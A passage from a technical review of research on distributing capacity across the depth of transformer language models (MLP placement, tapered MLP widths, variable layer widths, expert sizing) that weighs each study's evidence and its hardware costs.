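| 285M, 12 layers | 35.2 billion | −0.51 | +4.28 | +3.15 |
| 285M, 12 layers | 70.4 billion | −2.59 | +3.18 | +1.65 |
| 1.2B, 40 layers | 26 billion | −1.39 | −0.70 | −0.48 |
| 1.2B, 40 layers | 52 billion | −1.41 | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| 1.2B, 40 layers | 104 billion | −2.13 | +0.04 | +0.62 |

The 1.2-billion-parameter run on 26 billion tokens is close to a repeat of the main experiment, which used 23 billion. The middle placement was 1.29 percent better than uniform in the main experiment but 0.70 percent worse in this run. With more training, it roughly tied with the baseline. Ikeda and colleagues describe the advantage of placing MLPs well as "a fundamental architectural property", but their larger models don't support a claim that strong.

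These runs also undermine the idea that deeper models do better with early MLPs. All three 1.2-billion-parameter versions have 40 layers, and the first placement did worst at every training length. The evidence for a shift towards the input therefore comes mainly from the 570-million-parameter models with 40 layers, which trained poorly.

The 12-layer result looks much more reliable. The middle and final placements beat the uniform model by 1.7 to 4.3 percent at every training length, and the first placement always did worse. The four lengths aren't independent repeats, though, because this kind of schedule lets researchers continue one run instead of starting again.

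In an earlier Japanese report, *Transformer LLMにおける層単位のFFN層の重要度検証*, the same group (池田, 矢野 and colleagues) compared two placements with a uniform model, using 2 billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens. The middle 70% placement averaged 0.71 percent worse than uniform, and the final 90% placement averaged 1.06 percent better. LAMBADA again had a large effect, this time in the other direction, with the middle placement 9 percent worse. Perplexity on WikiText was 1.6 percent lower than uniform for the middle placement and 1.1 percent lower for the final one. 池田 and colleagues concluded that MLPs matter most from the middle of the model to the end.

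In the two papers, the middle placement's gain on WikiText is 0.011 nats at 1.2 billion parameters and 0.016 at 2 billion. These figures are a more believable estimate of its benefit than the averages over tests, which change sign between experiments. Neither paper reports the variation between runs, so even this gain could be noise. The experiments do show that a model can perform about as well without MLPs in 10 to 30 percent of its layers, provided the other MLPs get the parameters.

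### An importance score for each layer

Ikeda and colleagues also combined their results into a score for each layer's MLP. Removing several MLPs at once doesn't show how much each one contributed to the drop in performance, so they divided the drop equally among the layers, as an assumption. In the 40-layer model, the "final 50%" version has no MLPs in layers 1 to 20 and scores 2.04 percent below the baseline, so each of those layers gets $2.04/20 = 0.102$ from that version.

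Let $D_c$ be the set of layers without MLPs in version $c$, and $R_c$ that version's average improvement. If layer $\ell$ has no MLP in $C_\ell$ of the versions, its raw score is

$$I_\ell = \frac{1}{C_\ell}\sum_{c\,:\,\ell \in D_c} \frac{-R_c}{|D_c|}.$$

They then subtracted the mean score and divided by the standard deviation, so a positive score means above-average importance. The positive scores were in layers 3 to 10 of the 12-layer model, 7 to 18 of the 24-layer model, and 5 to 28 of the 40-layer model. The first and last layers were below average in all three models.

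The score assumes that all the removed MLPs contribute equally to the damage, which is a strong assumption. If removing ten MLPs does damage because one of them was essential, the other nine get the same score as that one. The score also ignores that every version that removes some MLPs enlarges the others. A poor result may come from concentrating the parameters in too few layers rather than from losing the removed MLPs.

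This second problem favours the middle layers even when position makes no difference. The central layers have MLPs in every "middle" version and lack them only in the "first" and "final" versions that concentrate the MLPs in half the layers or fewer, and those versions do badly for other reasons. The end layers also lack MLPs in many of the good versions that put them in 70 or 90 percent of the layers.

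Suppose, for example, that only the percentage matters in a 40-layer model, and that versions with 10 or 30 percent score −5, those with 50 percent score 0, and those with 70 or 90 percent score +2. Layer 20 then gets a raw score of 0.13 and layer 1 gets −0.07, so the middle looks more important even though position has no effect. Some of the central peak that Ikeda and colleagues found must come from this. The direct comparisons between placements with the same percentage are better evidence, but only the 12-layer ones still gave a clear result when the researchers changed the training schedule.

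### Tapering MLP width with depth

Bayat and colleagues kept an MLP in every layer and changed only its width. They started with a 440-million-parameter transformer, divided its layers into three blocks, and compared different ways of distributing the same total MLP width across the blocks.

| Profile | Perplexity | Difference from uniform (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Early-heavy | 15.96 | −0.020 |
| Uniform | 16.28 | |
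| Middle-heavy | 16.61 | +0.020 |
| Late-heavy | 17.29 | +0.060 |

The early-heavy and late-heavy profiles differ by 0.08 nats, a much clearer gap than Baroian and Notebomer found when they changed attention and MLPs together. The middle-heavy result contradicts what Ikeda and colleagues recommend.

The late-heavy profile lost three times as much as the early-heavy one gained. That is what diminishing returns would predict. Let $t$ measure the tilt, with 1 for the early-heavy profile, 0 for uniform and −1 for late-heavy. The simplest curve through the three results is

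$$\Delta L(t) = 0.02\,t^2 - 0.04\,t,$$

which has its minimum at $t = 1$. On this rough estimate, the early-heavy profile was already about as tilted as it should be, and a steeper one would have gained nothing. A smoother profile could still do better, since the test had only three different widths.

Bayat and colleagues therefore tried smooth schedules and chose a cosine. If the first layer has MLP width $w_{\text{start}}$ and the last has $w_{\text{end}}$, layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, counting from 0, has width

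$$w_\ell = w_{\text{end}} + \frac{w_{\text{start}} - w_{\text{end}}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi \ell}{L-1}\right).$$

The widths start at 1.5 times the baseline, end at 0.5 times, and average to the baseline width. These endpoints were chosen after a sweep over schedules and ranges. For GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and an MLP width of 4096, the rule gives these widths before rounding. The third column shows the widths on a straight line between the same endpoints.

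| Layer | Cosine | Linear | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,144 | 6,144 | 0 |
| 5 | 5,685 | 5,254 | +431 |
| 11 | 4,236 | 4,185 | +51 |
| 12 | 3,956 | 4,007 | −51 |
| 18 | 2,507 | 2,938 | −431 |
| 23 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 0 |

The cosine stays near its maximum for the first few layers, falls fastest in the middle and levels off near the end.

### A suspiciously large gain

The cosine schedule lowered the 440-million-parameter model's perplexity from 16.28 with uniform widths to 14.44, a gain of 0.12 nats. That is six times the gain of the three-block profile, and it is hard to explain. The cosine and linear schedules differ by at most about a tenth of the baseline width in any layer, yet at the chosen range the cosine's loss was 0.10 nats lower. The linear schedule was only about 0.02 nats better than uniform.

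In the 24-layer example, the linear schedule moves 13 percent of the total MLP width from the upper half of the layers to the lower half, and the cosine schedule moves 16 percent. If the results are typical, moving the first 13 percent gained 0.02 nats and rearranging a little more gained another 0.10. With diminishing returns, the second gain would normally be smaller than the first. Perhaps the shape of the schedule matters for some reason nobody has identified, but a gain this large needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

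Ordinary variation between runs does not easily explain the 0.10-nat difference either. If the loss had a standard deviation of 0.022 nats between runs, as Mudarisov and colleagues found at this size, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.03, less than a third of the difference observed here. Choosing the best result of a sweep makes a lucky run more likely, and an accidental difference in how the models trained could also be responsible.

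### Larger models and other architectures

Bayat and colleagues then applied the same cosine to models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, training the smaller ones on 50 billion tokens and the larger ones on 100 billion. They tapered the MLPs of a standard transformer, a transformer with gated attention, and two designs with a memory that updates as the model reads, Hope-attention and Titans.

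| Model | WikiText, uniform | WikiText, tapered | Gain (nats) | LAMBADA gain (nats) | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 760M | 21.86 | 21.42 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.59 |
| Gated attention, 760M | 20.74 | 19.98 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.27 |
| Hope-attention, 760M | 20.62 | 20.50 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.36 |
| Titans, 760M | 21.58 | 20.77 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, 1.3B | 17.39 | 17.17 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.33 |
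| Gated attention, 1.3B | 16.03 | 15.92 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.29 |
| Hope-attention, 1.3B | 15.91 | 15.94 | −0.002 | 0.037 | 0.10 |
| Titans, 1.3B | 16.05 | 15.76 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.35 |

The standard transformers gained only 0.02 and 0.01 nats on WikiText, about a sixth and a tenth of the gain in the sweep. These results aren't strictly comparable with the sweep, which used held-out text from the same source as the training data. Still, the three-block and linear profiles also gained 0.02 nats, so that figure looks more realistic.

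The gains are small but consistent. Average accuracy and LAMBADA perplexity improved in all eight comparisons, and WikiText perplexity improved in seven. If tapering made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, average accuracy would rise in all eight only once in 256 times. Bayat and colleagues give one figure per model and no spread between runs, so the agreement across models is the best evidence that the effect is real. It is weaker evidence for an effect in any single model, where a gain of 0.01 nats could easily be luck.

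Bayat and colleagues' WikiText results suggest that the benefit diminishes in larger models, although they argue that it doesn't. Between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the gain shrank in all four architectures, from an average of 0.025 nats to 0.009. The average gain in accuracy fell from 0.55 points to 0.27. LAMBADA is the exception, where the gain grew in two architectures and shrank in the other two. Two sizes are too few to extrapolate from, and Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model may need a different range of widths.

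Scaling the uniform transformer from 760 million parameters and 50 billion tokens to 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens lowered its WikiText loss by 0.23 nats. Tapering the smaller model lowered its loss by about a tenth as much, with no extra parameters or training computation.

Using narrower MLPs in later layers did not hurt the models' ability to find details in a long text. The appendix reports tests of whether the models can retrieve a number or code hidden in up to 16,000 tokens of other text. The tapered models' accuracy fell in only four of 48 comparisons, by at most 0.4 points. The largest improvement was 2.2 points, for Titans on the longest texts, but most differences were below one point.

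Bayat and colleagues attribute the advantage of early width to the alignment of later MLP outputs with the residual stream.

### A repeat with five seeds

Mudarisov and colleagues came closest to replicating the result. They trained 440-million-parameter models with uniform MLPs and with a cosine taper based on Bayat and colleagues' design, using five seeds for each. They also tested profiles derived from measurements of a trained uniform model instead of a fixed curve.

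To get such a profile, they recorded the token vectors before and after each MLP added its output, and scaled them all to the same length. They then measured how much the MLP changed the arrangement of the tokens, which they call geometric work. Gromov–Wasserstein work compares the distances between tokens before and after, while the topological version compares the loops in the cloud of points the tokens form. Without scaling, both measures grow with the residual stream and overstate the work done by later layers.

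Mudarisov and colleagues used the measured work as the difficulty term in their width formula and treated all layers as equally sensitive to errors. In the pretrained models they examined, work was highest in the earliest layers and fell through the middle layers, sometimes rising slightly near the end. The width profiles are therefore mostly wider in the early layers, but they can have bumps that a cosine would smooth out.

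| Profile | Loss | Difference from uniform (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.449 ± 0.022 | |
| Cosine taper | 3.446 ± 0.022 | −0.003 |
| Topological work | 3.430 ± 0.023 | −0.019 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein work | 3.433 ± 0.028 | −0.016 |
| Deliberately misaligned | 3.515 ± 0.098 | +0.066 |

The cosine gained 0.003 nats, one-fortieth of the 0.12 nats that Bayat and colleagues found at the same size. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across seeds, so the difference between two five-seed means would have a standard error of about 0.014 if the runs were independent. By that estimate, the experiment rules out a gain of 0.12 nats in this setting but not one of 0.02. The cosine also performed about the same as uniform in three-seed runs with 128 and 256 million parameters.

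However, Mudarisov and colleagues worked in a different setting, training on a single GPU with OpenWebText, a recreation of the kind of web text used for GPT-2. They probably trained for much less time than Bayat and colleagues did, and a taper might need longer training before it helps. We can't settle this by comparing absolute losses, because the two groups used different text.

The measured profiles did better than the cosine by the margin one would expect from the larger tapered models, but this advantage isn't secure yet. Comparing models with the same seed should be more precise than the standard deviations suggest. However, Mudarisov and colleagues don't report how much the paired differences varied, and they caution against treating the gaps as proof that one profile is better. In the smaller models, the 95 percent intervals for the profiles included zero and overlapped one another.

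The three-block test is better evidence that late-heavy MLPs hurt than the misaligned control, whose large loss is hard to interpret. The control's standard deviation is over four times that of the uniform model, so one or two bad runs may account for much of the damage. The control also isn't a clean late-heavy profile. Mudarisov and colleagues describe it in words but don't list its widths. They reversed a topological profile but also stopped scaling the token vectors. Unscaled work rises with depth, so its reverse could even favour early layers.

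### Larger experts in deeper layers

In mixture-of-experts models, a designer can also change the size of the experts without changing a layer's total capacity. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave deeper layers fewer but larger experts. In its 3.4-billion-parameter model, the first four expert layers have 640 experts each and use 20 per token. The seven layers above them have 448 experts each, about 43 percent larger, and use 14 per token. Every layer has nearly the same number of parameters and does nearly the same amount of computation.

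Wang and colleagues based the direction on intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the token vectors vary in locally. Intrinsic dimension rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle or later, and declined slightly near the output. They reasoned that inputs with higher intrinsic dimension need larger experts.

Over three training runs, their design averaged 52.0 percent on nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 51.4 percent for the best model with the same experts in every layer. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 56.9 and 56.0 percent. The standard deviations across runs were 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

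This doesn't contradict the early-heavy results, because the deeper layers got no additional parameters. Mudarisov and colleagues also found the lowest intrinsic dimension in the early layers, but they gave those layers wider MLPs because of the work they measured there. A layer may benefit from larger experts without benefiting from a larger share of the model's parameters.

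## Does varying the width of whole layers help, and what does it cost?

Varying the layer width $d$, unlike the MLP width, requires a rule for handling the coordinates that a narrower layer does not process. Wu and colleagues found a simple rule. Their best models had wide layers at both ends and narrower layers in the upper middle. These models had a lower loss than uniform models with the same number of parameters, and they needed slightly less computation and about a tenth less memory for attention. But they also had a wider residual stream, which might by itself have lowered the loss.

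### Layers that use a slice of the stream

In this design, the residual stream is as wide as the widest layer. A layer of width $d_\ell$ reads the first $d_\ell$ coordinates of each token's vector and adds its output $u_\ell$ to those same coordinates. The others pass by unchanged, so coordinate $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_{\ell,i} = \begin{cases} x_{\ell-1,i} + u_{\ell,i} & \text{if } i \le d_\ell\\ x_{\ell-1,i} & \text{if } i > d_\ell.\end{cases}$$

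Suppose three layers have widths of 4, 2 and 4. The second layer changes only coordinates 1 and 2. The third layer gets coordinates 1 and 2 from the second layer and coordinates 3 and 4 from the first. Carrying coordinates 3 and 4 forward adds no parameters.

The matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back have the same width as in the uniform model. If the first layer is wider, its extra coordinates start at zero, and the output stage does not use them.

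The width shrinks by a constant factor per layer from the first layer to the narrowest, then grows by another constant factor per layer until the last layer is as wide as the first. The designer chooses the position and width of the narrowest layer, and the parameter budget determines the rest.

### Why the attention cache shrinks

A layer's parameter count is proportional to $d_\ell^2$. To match a uniform model of width $d$, the squared widths must therefore average to $d^2$. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

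$$d^2 = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell^2 = \bar d^{\,2} + \text{Var}(d_\ell),$$

where $\bar d$ is the average width. If the widths differ at all, the variance is positive and $\bar d$ is smaller than $d$.

The average width matters because of the attention cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them as it generates text. In ordinary attention, a layer of width $d_\ell$ stores $2d_\ell$ numbers per token, so the cache's total size is proportional to the average width.

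A model with two layers of width 1,000 has the same number of parameters as one with layers of width 1,400 and 200, because $1400^2 + 200^2 = 2 \cdot 1000^2$. The second model's average width is only 800, so its cache holds 3,200 numbers per token instead of 4,000, a 20 percent reduction. Comparing tokens in attention also takes 20 percent less compute, while multiplying by the weights takes the same amount.

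### Which shape works best

Wu and colleagues compared uniform, early-heavy, late-heavy, middle-heavy and narrow-middle models with 500 million parameters. They tried nine settings each for the middle-heavy and narrow-middle shapes and three each for the early-heavy and late-heavy ones. The narrow-middle models did best, although they had expected the middle-heavy shape to win because researchers often associate the middle layers with meaning.

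They then varied the position and width of the narrowest layer in models with 200 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. No single setting was best at every size, but the pattern was similar enough for them to settle on one rule, which places the narrowest layer at 75 percent of the depth and gives it 30 percent of the uniform model's width.

The uniform model with 2 billion parameters has 40 layers of width 1,600. Solving the formulas for a matching variable-width model gives approximately these widths:

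| Layer | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 3,030 | 1,710 | 910 | 480 | 1,210 | 3,030 |

This profile also puts most of its capacity in the early layers. The width falls slowly over 30 layers and recovers over only 10, so the first 10 layers have more than half of the layer parameters and the first 20 have about two-thirds. The result agrees better with the tapered MLPs of Bayat and colleagues than the name "narrow-middle" suggests, because both designs put most of the capacity near the input. Wu and colleagues also widen the last few layers. That fits the removal tests, in which the last layer mattered far more than those just below it.

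It fits Ikeda and colleagues' findings less well, since they recommend concentrating MLPs in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the best profile may differ when attention and the rest of the layer change along with the MLP.

### The gain in loss

The table compares each variable-width model with a uniform one. The mixture-of-experts models have 3 billion parameters and use about 1 billion per token.

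| Model | Uniform | Variable width | Gain (nats) | Less computation | Smaller average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200M | 3.452 | 3.430 | 0.022 | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| 500M | 3.138 | 3.099 | 0.039 | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| 1B | 2.926 | 2.890 | 0.036 | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| 2B | 2.751 | 2.726 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 10.9% |
| Mixture of experts | 2.726 | 2.710 | 0.016 | 4.6% | 10.9% |

Wu and colleagues used the three smallest models to choose the rule, so the gains on those models may be slightly overstated. The 2-billion-parameter and mixture-of-experts models are a cleaner test. Their gains of 0.025 and 0.016 nats are about the size of the 0.022-nat variation between seeds that Mudarisov and colleagues found, though in much smaller training runs. Wu and colleagues report only one run per model, so their results don't show how much seeds vary at these sizes. Still, the variable-width model did better in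 all five comparisons, which would happen by chance only one time in 32.

The 2-billion-parameter model also improved on other text, with its perplexity on WikiText falling from 16.96 to 16.32 (0.038 nats). Its average accuracy on 11 tests rose from 56.1 to 57.2 percent. The mixture-of-experts model improved by 0.023 nats on WikiText, but its average accuracy stayed at 57.8 percent.

These gains are somewhat larger than those from tapering MLPs at similar sizes, although the two groups trained on different data. *Sliding Networks* (2026) gave some depths more MLP units and attention heads, with one run per allocation, but concluded that the results did not establish a general benefit from moving capacity to any particular depth.

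### Where the 22 percent saving comes from

Wu and colleagues also estimate that a variable-width model could reach the uniform 2-billion-parameter model's loss of 2.751 with 22 percent less training computation. They based this estimate on a curve of loss against computation fitted for each design. The same method gives a 15 percent reduction in average width, and so in the attention cache.

At equal size, the 2-billion-parameter model used only 2.5 percent less computation. The rest of the estimated 22 percent saving comes from needing a smaller model and less text to reach the same loss. Nobody trained that smaller model, but the estimate is reasonable because a straight line between the 1-billion and 2-billion-parameter results, with computation on a logarithmic scale, gives a saving of about 20 percent.

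The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the loss. A change of 0.01 nats in the larger variable-width model's final loss would move the straight-line estimate to 14 percent if the loss were higher, or 25 percent if it were lower.

The gains in the table give little reason to expect the advantage to grow with model size, although the fitted curves suggest it might. The gain rose from 0.022 nats at 200 million parameters to 0.039 at 500 million, then fell to 0.025 at 2 billion, so the curves' prediction depends heavily on the smallest model's weak result.

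### Unequal layers or a wider stream?

In the 2-billion-parameter variable-width model, the residual stream has about 3,030 coordinates, nearly twice as many as in the uniform model. Most of the middle layers can't access the coordinates above 1,600, so the early layers can use them to send information directly to the last few layers, which isn't possible in a uniform model. The gain could come from giving layers the right sizes, from the extra coordinates in the stream, or from both.

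Wu and colleagues tried three ways of filling the extra coordinates when the layers widen again. They tested several settings of each at 500 million parameters and report the best result for each.

| Method | Loss | Gain over uniform (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 3.138 | |
| Carry old values forward | 3.099 | 0.039 |
| Fill with zeros | 3.124 | 0.014 |
| Compute with a learned matrix | 3.150 | −0.012 |

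When the upper coordinates are filled with zeros, the layers still have unequal widths, but whatever the early layers wrote in those coordinates is lost at the narrow point, and about two-thirds of the gain disappears. This shows how much the design relies on the bypass, but not how much of the gain each of the two explanations accounts for. Filling with zeros may itself hurt the model, which would hide some of the benefit of unequal widths. The model also still has a wide stream in its first and last layers, so even the remaining 0.014 nats may not come from the widths alone.

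A uniform model with a wider stream would be a better control. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residuals*, trained something close to one. They kept 12 equal layers of width 768, grouped them into four blocks of three, and added an outer stream of width 1,536 that connects the blocks. With $h_b$ for the outer stream after block $b$ and $\Phi_b$ for the block's ordinary layers,

$$h_b = \text{Norm}\big(h_{b-1} + W_b\,\Phi_b(R_b\,h_{b-1})\big).$$

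The learned matrix $R_b$ maps the wide stream down to the layers' width, and $W_b$ maps the block's result back up. The normalization keeps the stream from growing with depth. The table shows what each part contributes.

| Version | Loss | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.194 | |
| Extra normalization only | 3.171 | 0.023 |
| All parts, stream not widened | 3.157 | 0.037 |
| All parts, stream doubled | 3.130 | 0.064 |
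| Stream doubled, no extra normalization | 3.155 | 0.039 |
| Stream doubled, fixed random matrices | 3.161 | 0.033 |

With all layers equally wide, doubling the stream's width lowered the loss by 0.027 nats, from 3.157 to 3.130. The total gain from variable width in the 2-billion-parameter model was about the same, so a wider stream could explain most of what Wu and colleagues found.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the matrices that connect the layers to the wide stream add about 12 million parameters, whereas Wu and colleagues added none. Wang and colleagues argue that the width matters more than the matrices, because a model with a narrower outer stream did no better than extra normalization alone, despite having more parameters. Second, the matrices had to be trained. With fixed random matrices, the doubled stream was only 0.010 nats better than normalization alone. The slices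 in the variable-width design are also fixed, but all its layers share the lower coordinates, which random matrices don't guarantee.

Other designs also widen the stream without changing the layers. In *Virtual Width Networks* (2025), a mixture-of-experts model with a stream eight times as wide as its layers reached the baseline's loss with 40% of the training tokens. Each doubling of the stream's width lowered the loss by only about 0.007 nats, but late in a long training run, even a small drop in loss can require much more text.

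To separate the two explanations, someone could train a model with equal-width layers in a wide stream, where the middle layers use a slice that only partly overlaps the one used by the first and last layers. This model would have the bypass but not the unequal widths. If it performed as well as the variable-width model, differences in layer width would hardly matter.

### The collapse in the middle layers

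Wu and colleagues suggest another reason for the gain, which is that narrow middle layers make better use of their capacity. In many trained models, the token vectors in the middle layers seem to collapse into very few directions. To measure this, let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the vectors of all the tokens, let $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_r$ be its singular values, and compute

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

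This is the matrix entropy, which is zero when all the vectors lie along one line and highest when they spread evenly over all $r$ directions. In the uniform 2-billion-parameter model, the entropy dropped almost to zero in the middle layers, but this drop did not occur in the variable-width model.

The collapse is less dramatic than it sounds. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced it to a single token, usually the marker that opens the text, whose vector becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer than before. If $c$ is that vector's squared length divided by the total squared length of all the others, they prove that

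$$p_1 \ge \frac{c}{c+1}.$$

Suppose one token in a 1,000-token text has a vector of length 1,000 and the other 999 have vectors of length 1. Then $c$ is about 1,000 and $p_1$ is at least 0.999. The entropy is at most about 0.02 bits out of a possible 10, even if the other 999 vectors point in all directions.

An experiment on Llama-3-8B supports this explanation. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the opening token, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The removal also stopped most heads in the middle layers from directing much of their attention to the opening token. Normally they do, and because that token's value vector is close to zero, they add almost nothing to the residual stream. This normal behavior may help explain why pruning can delete so many attention parts with little loss in performance.

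A further problem is that Wu and colleagues calculated the variable-width model's entropy over the whole wide stream. The narrowest layer cannot access 84 percent of those coordinates, which hold what earlier layers wrote. The high entropy may come from these stored values and reveal little about what the narrow layer does. Measuring only the coordinates that the layer uses, without the opening token, would be more informative.

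Their measurements inside the MLPs are better evidence. On about 253,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, they counted how often each hidden unit was active, and found that the variable-width model used its units more evenly. One extreme token can't have much effect on such a count. They also computed an effective number of units,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2},$$

where $e_i$ is the sum of unit $i$'s squared activations. It equals the number of units when all contribute equally and 1 when a single unit dominates. By about layer 10, the uniform model's effective number had fallen below 5 percent of its units, while the variable-width model kept about 1,000 effective units in its middle layers. This second measure is sensitive to extreme activations, so the opening token could account for some of the difference.

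It isn't clear that a model should avoid compression. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that the compressed middle layers give the best vectors for tasks such as search and classification. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors separate texts by meaning only in later layers, after the entropy has begun to rise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that loosening the rigid pattern of the extreme token improved performance on several tasks.

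It is also unclear which part of a middle layer a designer should shrink to reduce compression. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the vectors occupy, at the most compressed layer of two models. Attention raised effective rank by 5 percent on average, and the MLP lowered it by 7 percent. Wu and colleagues narrowed both, so the effects could partly cancel.

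### Many shapes on real hardware

The savings in the table are counted in arithmetic operations, not time. A chip runs each matrix multiplication with a small program called a kernel, which engineers tune for particular matrix sizes. A uniform model uses the same few sizes in every layer, whereas the variable-width model with 2 billion parameters needs dozens. Every layer divides its width among 16 attention heads, so head size ranges from 30 in the narrowest layer to about 190 in the widest. Engineers usually tune attention kernels for head sizes such as 64 and 128.

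Wu and colleagues acknowledge that efficient training would need kernels for many shapes, and that cutting slices from the stream and copying the rest adds overhead. They expect custom kernels to recover most of the lost speed, but they don't report how long their models took to train. If the 22 percent saving holds, some of it would remain as long as each operation took less than about 28 percent longer on average. A slowdown of about 2.6 percent would cancel the 2.5 percent saving at equal size.

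Large models also have to run on many chips at once. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers, and the slowest group limits the speed of the whole pipeline. If four groups each take 10 layers of the uniform 2-billion-parameter model, each does a quarter of the work. With the same split in the variable-width model, the first group does about 53 percent of the work, so training would run at less than half the speed.

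A better division would put 3 layers in the first group, 6 in the second, 25 in the third and 6 in the fourth. Each group would do 23 to 27 percent of the computation, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, but the third group would have to store almost three times as much attention cache as the first. Narrow layers are also a problem for tensor parallelism, which splits every matrix among several chips. With eight chips, each would handle only 60 coordinates of the narrowest layer, which is very little computation for the communication it requires.

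The slowdown from unequal layers has been measured only in much smaller models. *Crown, Frame, Reverse* attributes the roughly 5 percent slowdown of its 12-layer late-heavy model to the chip switching kernels whenever the layer size changes. The 18-layer unequal models were at most 2.4 percent slower than their baseline, perhaps because the baseline's sizes were a poor fit for the hardware. All these models had the same width in every layer, so they involved fewer shapes than a variable-width model would.

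Widening the stream while keeping the layers equal slows the model too, mainly because the chip has to move more data to and from memory. Wang and colleagues measured the speed of carefully optimized versions of several designs. Their own design ran at 92 to 93 percent of the ordinary model's speed, because it accesses the wide stream only between blocks. Designs that mix a stream four times as wide at every layer ran at 80 to 88 percent.

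### What released models do

Most large released models still use the same width in every layer. For example, all 93 layers of Kimi K3 have a width of 7,168, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). MLPs and experts are also usually the same size in every layer. Exceptions include OpenELM, whose layers get larger with depth, and the NVIDIA models whose layers became unequal through a search after training.

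Developers vary the type of layer much more freely than the width. In Kimi K3, 69 layers use linear attention, which uses fewer computing resources and keeps a fixed-size memory instead of a growing cache. *DASC* (2026) lists 96 heads for each of these layers. The other layers use full attention. Nemotron 3 Nano mixes expert, Mamba and attention layers, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has experts in all 48 layers, as *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) notes.

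Models usually mix attention types to process long texts more efficiently. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe a pattern of three layers that attend only to nearby tokens followed by one that attends to the full context, repeated through the whole model. They chose it for efficiency and good performance on long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) alternates two kinds of compressed attention for similar reasons. A repeating pattern makes neighbouring layers different but gives the early, middle and late parts of the model about the same capacity. It also makes the model easy to divide among chips.

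The main difference that does depend on depth is that many developers of mixture-of-experts models use an ordinary MLP instead of experts in the first few layers. Sirovatka and colleagues do this "to stabilize early representations". Hernanz (2026) collects other developers' reasons in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*. DeepSeekMoE has an ordinary MLP in its first layer because the work there took longer to spread evenly over the experts, and IQuest-Q1 has one to reduce the same imbalance. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first expert layer received almost five times its fair share of tokens early in training and about 12 times later on.

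These reasons concern the router, the small component that assigns tokens to experts, rather than how much capacity the first layers need. Hernanz traced the problem in two small models trained with Muon, the optimizer that most leading open mixture-of-experts models now use. The inputs to the first router all shared a direction, so the router tended to favor the same experts for every token. Subtracting the average input removed the overload and changed the loss by less than 0.003 nats.

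Some newer models avoid the exception. DeepSeek-V4 replaced the ordinary first layers with expert layers that assign each token to experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity, so those layers don't need to learn routing. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has experts in all 48 layers because other balancing methods kept training stable and a uniform design was simpler.

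Models that keep ordinary first layers have the fewest parameters near the input, because one MLP normally has far fewer than a full set of experts. Wu and colleagues and Bayat and colleagues would put the most parameters there. But developers can make the ordinary MLP wide enough that each layer does about the same computation per token, so this practice is not evidence for late-heavy models.

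## Do tests on trained models predict which allocation trains best?

Pruning and linearization suggest different allocations. In most pruning experiments the later layers were the easiest to remove, apart from the last one, which suggests shrinking the late layers and keeping the last at full size. *Crown, Frame, Reverse* describes a pruning method that does almost this to Llama-3.1-8B. It leaves the first and last layers whole, cuts the second to half size and makes the rest progressively smaller, down to less than a quarter of full size. Linearization did the most damage near both ends of several models, so Balogh proposed large MLPs in the first and last layers and narrower ones in between.

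Pruning studies do not all predict the same allocation. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024) got its best results by deleting the last layers, including the final one. In *Pruning Large Language Models via Accuracy Predictor* (2023), the layers at both ends mattered most for perplexity, but the middle layers mattered more for MMLU. A designer would therefore make the middle layers narrower than the ends if guided by perplexity, but wider if guided by MMLU.

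### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows the results of training models with unequal layers from scratch. Gains marked "W" were measured on Wikipedia text and the others on text like the training data, except for *DeLighT*, which trained and tested on Wikipedia.

| Study | What varied | Parameters | Best profile | Gain over uniform (nats) | Runs per model | Uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
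| *DeLighT* | Linear maps inside layers | 17M | Late-heavy | 0.05 | 1 | More but narrower maps |
| OpenELM | MLP width, heads | 1.1B | Late-heavy (only one tried) | Unknown | 1 | None |
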